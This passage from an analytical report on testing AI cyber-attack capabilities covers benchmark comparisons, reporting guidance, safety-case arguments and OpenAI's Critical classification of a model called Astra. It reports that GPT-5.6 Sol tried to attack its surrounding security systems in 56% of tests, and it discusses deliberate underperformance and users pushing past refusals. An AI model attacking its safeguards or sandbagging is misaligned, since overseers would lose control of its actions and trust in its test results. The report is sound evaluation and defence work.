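On the defensive questions, making more tool calls did not necessarily lead to a higher score. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation depends more on disciplined searching than on a large budget. The results fit that conclusion, but the set-up also limited how much a larger budget could help. Each attempt was limited to 250 messages, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached that cap in 14 of 93 attempts at the higher spending limit.

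The defensive costs include fees for outside services, such as $1.29 for a web domain's ownership history, but exclude the log-search system, the servers and the time people would spend checking the agent's answers. For a real security team, those could easily cost more than the model.

Kassianik and colleagues also checked whether models could answer without investigating. They removed the logs and every tool, but supplied the official answers to earlier questions where later ones depended on them. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 77.2% of the points, compared with 91.4% in the full test. Without the earlier answers, Sol earned 50.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18.4%, although Terra scored slightly higher than Sol in the full test, at 92.1%. Two agents with almost the same score may therefore have relied on memory to very different degrees. The check can't show how much Sol relied on memory in the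 full test, because it may have investigated questions it could already answer.

### Two comparisons of open and closed models

#### AISI's gap of four to seven months

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones by finding a closed model with similar results for each open model and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges, a gap of four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

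The study fixed the tasks, the number of attempts and the token limits. It allowed five attempts at each narrow task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI also repeated the narrow comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. This is good evidence that the low token limit did not cause the result.

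The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking, so it must trail the best closed models by more than seven months on that test.

AISI did not hold cost constant across models. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus 4.6 run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 3% chance of finishing the range in each run, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 88% of the time. If it always got stuck at the same step, the extra runs would not help. AISI's averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

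A gap in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. GLM-5.2's results show how long open developers took to match the closed models of February, but not how long they will take to match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger step forward. AISI warns against using the study to predict that.

#### Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used the same range and limits as AISI's study. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, including partial credit. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The Wilson interval for 0 of 41 is zero to about 9%, so luck does not plausibly explain that gap.

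The institutes switched off system-level safeguards only on the US models. The comparison of skill is still reasonable, although a few unnoticed refusals could have lowered Kimi K3's score.

The institutes also placed the models on a common scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, its position is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' positions are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's interval is wider as a result, but it can't account for how the model would have done on untested skills.

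The assessment doesn't give a gap in months, so Kimi K3 can't be added directly to AISI's series. AISI planned to run the same tests on the model once its weights were public.

### What the published guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies only to automated benchmark tests, of agents as well as models.

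The international network has members from nine countries and the European Union. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the points its members agreed on in February reflect much of the US draft. The network's longer guide followed in July. Its most useful advice on comparability is to separate how models produce answers from how testers mark them. Marking should always be the same, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Lab A and Lab B could therefore keep different prompts but would have to agree on whether an unintended flaw counts.

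As a rule of thumb, the network also recommends using 70% to 80% of tasks to adjust the set-up and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. This works badly for small cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench would have only 8 to 12 tasks left for scoring, and solving 6 of 12 gives an interval of 25% to 75%. For a benchmark of this size, it would be better to adjust the agent on other tasks and keep the whole set for scoring.

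The guide's bigger limitation is that it does not cover agentic evaluations. Much of its advice still applies, but it refers readers elsewhere for agent reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes, which matter a great deal in cyber tests. The network has some practical experience with agents. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint test, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, that aimed to develop shared testing methods and covered cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next round of guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

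### What testers should keep secret

Publishing test materials lets other people find mistakes, but a full set of cyber tasks may be a collection of working attacks. ISED gives three reasons to withhold material: it could help someone cause harm, reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, or end up in the training data of future models. Cyber tests can raise all three problems at once. A task built around an unpatched flaw is dangerous to publish before the flaw is fixed, and it may be worth keeping private afterward so that it can still be used as a test.

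ISED suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. A developer may need the exact prompt that defeated its filters, a government institute may need enough to check the finding, and the public may need only a general description. Testers who withhold their tasks can still explain how they built and checked them, and publish invented examples. ISED thinks testers would have to withhold a large share of a benchmark to protect it from leaking into training data, because developers can use even the published part to generate similar training material.

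Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the task list has changed. A changed list is one possible reason for AISI's two different scores for Mythos Preview on its expert tasks. A version number for the suite would have shown whether it had changed without revealing any tasks. NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that readers can tell a redesigned test from a minor correction. Testers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

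There is much less reason to keep the test conditions secret than the tasks. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of attempts, the token limit or whether the filters were on. A custom scaffold may be too useful to attackers to publish, but a report can usually describe its general design and tools. Nearly any public report can therefore include the items in this table, even if it has to withhold the tasks.

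| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| The question and the assumed attacker or defender | A test of maximum skill doesn't show whether safeguards work |
| Exact model version, provider and reasoning setting | One name can cover several versions, and some hosts run weaker copies |
| Benchmark version and any tasks left out | Removing hard or broken tasks changes the score |
| Scaffold, tools and internet access | These can make the same model much more or less capable |
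| Prompt and hints | A description of the flaw makes the task easier |
| Which safeguards were on, and the number of refusals | A refusal can look like a lack of skill |
| Attempts per task and how the testers combined them | A low pass@1 can become a high pass@30 |
| Limits on tokens, money, time and messages, and how often agents reached each | An agent that ran out of budget may not have reached its limit of ability |
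| Results at several budgets | Agents can change places as spending rises |
| Scoring rule, including partial credit and cheating | The same run can pass under one rule and fail under another |
| Raw counts, with intervals for runs, tasks or both | 3 of 10 and 300 of 1,000 are both 30% |
| How the testers reviewed the trajectories, and what they found | Broken tasks and shortcuts can distort a score in either direction |
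| Who paid for the test and who approved publication | A developer has an interest in how its model looks |
| What the testers withheld, and who else has checked it | Readers need to know which claims they are taking on trust |

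## From a test score to a claim about real attacks

A developer that wants to release a model has to get from "the agent solved 20% of the tasks" to a claim about what people could do with the model. Other industries call a document that sets out this kind of reasoning a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Writing out the argument lets critics identify exactly which step they reject.

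### From failure to safety

The simplest safety case for a model is that it couldn't do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument. Their *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI staff helped write, shows how to build one for cyber attacks.

The developer first chooses an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical person with no security training who wants to exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and then has to show that the model can't raise this person to the next tier, a security apprentice. Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the template uses CTFs as proxy tasks, with pass marks based on how people at each level perform without the model. It recommends starting with the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder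 ones.

In outline, the argument runs:

1. The agent failed the tasks.
2. The testers elicited it well.
3. The tasks are easier than the real attack.
4. Therefore, the agent can't carry out the real attack.

An agent that fails a task in all ten test runs might still succeed for an attacker who makes a hundred attempts. Testers can run the most important tasks many more times and check how far the failed runs got. Ten runs that never got past reconnaissance are better evidence that the agent can't do the task than ten that stopped one step short.

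The second premise is harder to defend, because a real attacker may know a better way to use the model than the testers do. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government might train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities. The model might also underperform on purpose, which they considered very unlikely for the models of 2024. They suggest setting pass marks low enough to leave a safety margin, so that a moderate improvement in the attacker's methods wouldn't make the model dangerous.

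RAND's two studies show how large that margin may need to be. In the first, people used chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on three chains of attack steps. On the easiest chain, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5, but the gains were generally not statistically significant. With 157 people divided by skill and by access to AI, even a fairly large gain is hard to distinguish from chance, so the result doesn't show that AI access made no difference.

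Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. In one case, a model used access that a different model had already gained, so some of the times may be too short. Still, a conclusion from the first study that AI couldn't help novices complete the harder attacks would have been wrong by April 2026, a month before RAND published that study.

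The third premise fails if a test is harder than a real attack in a way that matters, as AISI warned about the office computers in Cooling Tower. Attackers can also choose their methods. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote services. An agent that can't find a zero-day in a browser may still be able to write a convincing phishing email.

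Testers can answer this objection by testing all the common routes, but they can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on watching for new threats after release and taking the model offline if necessary. That won't work for a model whose weights are public, and it may be too slow for any model if the harm comes quickly.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

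*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could find flaws on a real network. The team gave ten professional testers and several agents student-level accounts on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent used the team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model delegates work to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. The comparison covers up to ten hours of work by each person and the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

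A finding earned points for its technical difficulty and its severity. The table shows some of the results.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

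The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The researchers designed both the agent and the scoring rule, but the result doesn't depend much on the rule. This version still came second when ranked by severity alone and third when ranked by difficulty alone. A bigger weakness is that each version ran only once.

Benchmark scores would have predicted these results poorly. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, the scaffold from the original Cybench study, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live university network, its score with ARTEMIS was nearly three times its score with CyAgent. Incalmo had greatly helped Claude Sonnet 4 on simulated networks, but with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing. The models were different, but Lin and colleagues attribute the failure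 to Incalmo's rigid plan.

The live test also shows that "easier" has to mean easier for the agent. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS struggled to use the page. On an older server, the professionals gave up because the page wouldn't load in their browsers, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It then found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising where to look. An attacker who told the same agent where to look could find more flaws with it.

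The study is weaker evidence about cost. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour, but the version that placed second cost $59, close to the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Neither version's cost includes the time of the researcher who watched the agent throughout.

### From success to danger

The argument in the other direction needs more premises:

1. The agent succeeded validly.
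2. The targets resemble real ones.
3. Real defences wouldn't stop it.
4. Someone could obtain the agent and run it.
5. Therefore, someone could use it to carry out real attacks.

Ruling out cheating isn't always enough to establish the first premise. The Astra models broke no rules on Zero Energy, but because of the router mistake, their success supports only a claim about attackers who are already inside. The argument then needs separate evidence that an attacker could get in.

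#### Do the targets resemble real ones?

Simulated networks are built by people, and Incalmo's failure shows that success on one can carry over badly. But agents also find serious flaws in real systems, where nobody planted them. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study from June 2026, describes how teams from nine public organisations used frontier models over a month to search their published code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens. One flaw let an outsider run code on a system supporting an important digital service by posting a specially written comment.

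That comes to about £32 per finding, but finding a weakness falls far short of carrying out an attack. Some of the weaknesses were already known and covered by other protections, and the teams found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. People also chose the targets and checked the results. The programme has since grown, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two government pilots have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

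*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a second trial, which came closer to an attack. AISI started agents with an ordinary researcher's access to a staging copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Reading source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. It also took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered. False alarms may be less of a problem for an attacker, who can simply try each suspected flaw, as long as the failed attempts don't alert anyone.

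#### Would real defences stop the agent?

None of this shows that an agent could get past a security team. In the university study, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. In AISI's staging trial, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume other credentials. A team that acted on those warnings might have stopped the attack.

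The danger argument is therefore strongest for organisations that lack such a team or respond slowly. Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests of attack alone leave this out. But in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC says that automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks because defenders have to avoid breaking the systems they protect.

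#### Could someone obtain and use it?

AISI tested Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off, an option customers don't have. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's reply that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users must be vetted separately to use its cyber functions. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring also apply to requests the model doesn't refuse.

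Refusals don't always stop a persistent user. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, but the models were older and less protected than Astra.

Open-weight models may make this premise true later even if it is false now. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. AISI warned against using its earlier measurements of the lag to make such predictions, but even with a lag of a year, open models would match Astra in 2027.

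### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A threshold turns these arguments into a decision by stating in advance what a developer will do if a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world.
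- Given only a broad goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

Neither condition includes a test score, so people have to judge how many systems count as "many", how well protected a "hardened" system must be, and what makes a strategy new.

OpenAI made that judgement in two stages. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which meant it could no longer rely on an inability argument. Without waiting for proof of danger, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

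The evidence for that conclusion included the perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI suspected was inflated, and the tests on 20 newer browser-engine flaws, during which Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In expert-led trials, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

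These trials are strong evidence that Astra can break into some hardened systems. The evidence for "many" is weaker, because the two main examples are one browser and one operating system. "Without human intervention" is also debatable, because OpenAI's experts stepped in during one browser trial to point Astra at the public release. Given the harm that could result from wrongly treating such a model as safe, classing it as Critical was still reasonable.

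The classification allowed a release if OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough. To check whether Astra would take unauthorised actions on its own, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible exploit tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Observing no attempts in these tests doesn't prove that Astra would never make one, and the result didn't hold in AISI's later simulation of supply-chain attacks.

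When OpenAI released Astra, it at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The company had set the threshold, run much of the testing and decided what the results meant, so AISI's later work matters as an outside check. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI thought the behaviour of both Astra models on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's classification.

### Do the findings about Astra conflict?

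Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That seems to contradict OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the NCSC's Haigh as saying that AISI's December result isn't proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

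Most of the disagreement disappears once the claims are separated.

| Source | What the evidence mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether Astra can break into hardened software when experts give it time and remove restrictions |
| Irregular | Whether Astra succeeded against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's own tests |
| AISI | Whether Astra can take over one hardened network from the inside, with nobody defending it |
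| NCSC | What those results mean for real organisations |

Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't invalidate its successes in OpenAI's. A single valid success shows that Astra can defeat some hardened software, while a failure may reflect a tougher target, a smaller budget or bad luck. The two companies may also have used "hardened" differently. Irregular itself judged that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems. One of its examples was a zero-day that let Astra run commands through a widely used database program.

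Some tension remains over the word "many" in OpenAI's first condition. If Astra could defeat most hardened systems, Irregular should have seen it do so at least once, assuming it tested Astra on more than a few. Irregular's summary doesn't say how many of its targets were fully hardened, so the result can't show how far Astra falls short, but it does count against the broadest reading of OpenAI's claim. A model can also reach the Critical level by meeting OpenAI's second condition, and AISI's result is more relevant to that condition.

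Haigh's statement is consistent with all of this because "reliably" and "any" set a very high bar. He also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Neither he nor AISI has measured that share. Estimating it would require testing a representative sample of real networks with their usual defenders at work, but the university study covered one network whose defenders had agreed to stand aside.

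Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. They can follow this advice without knowing the share or whether Astra is Critical.
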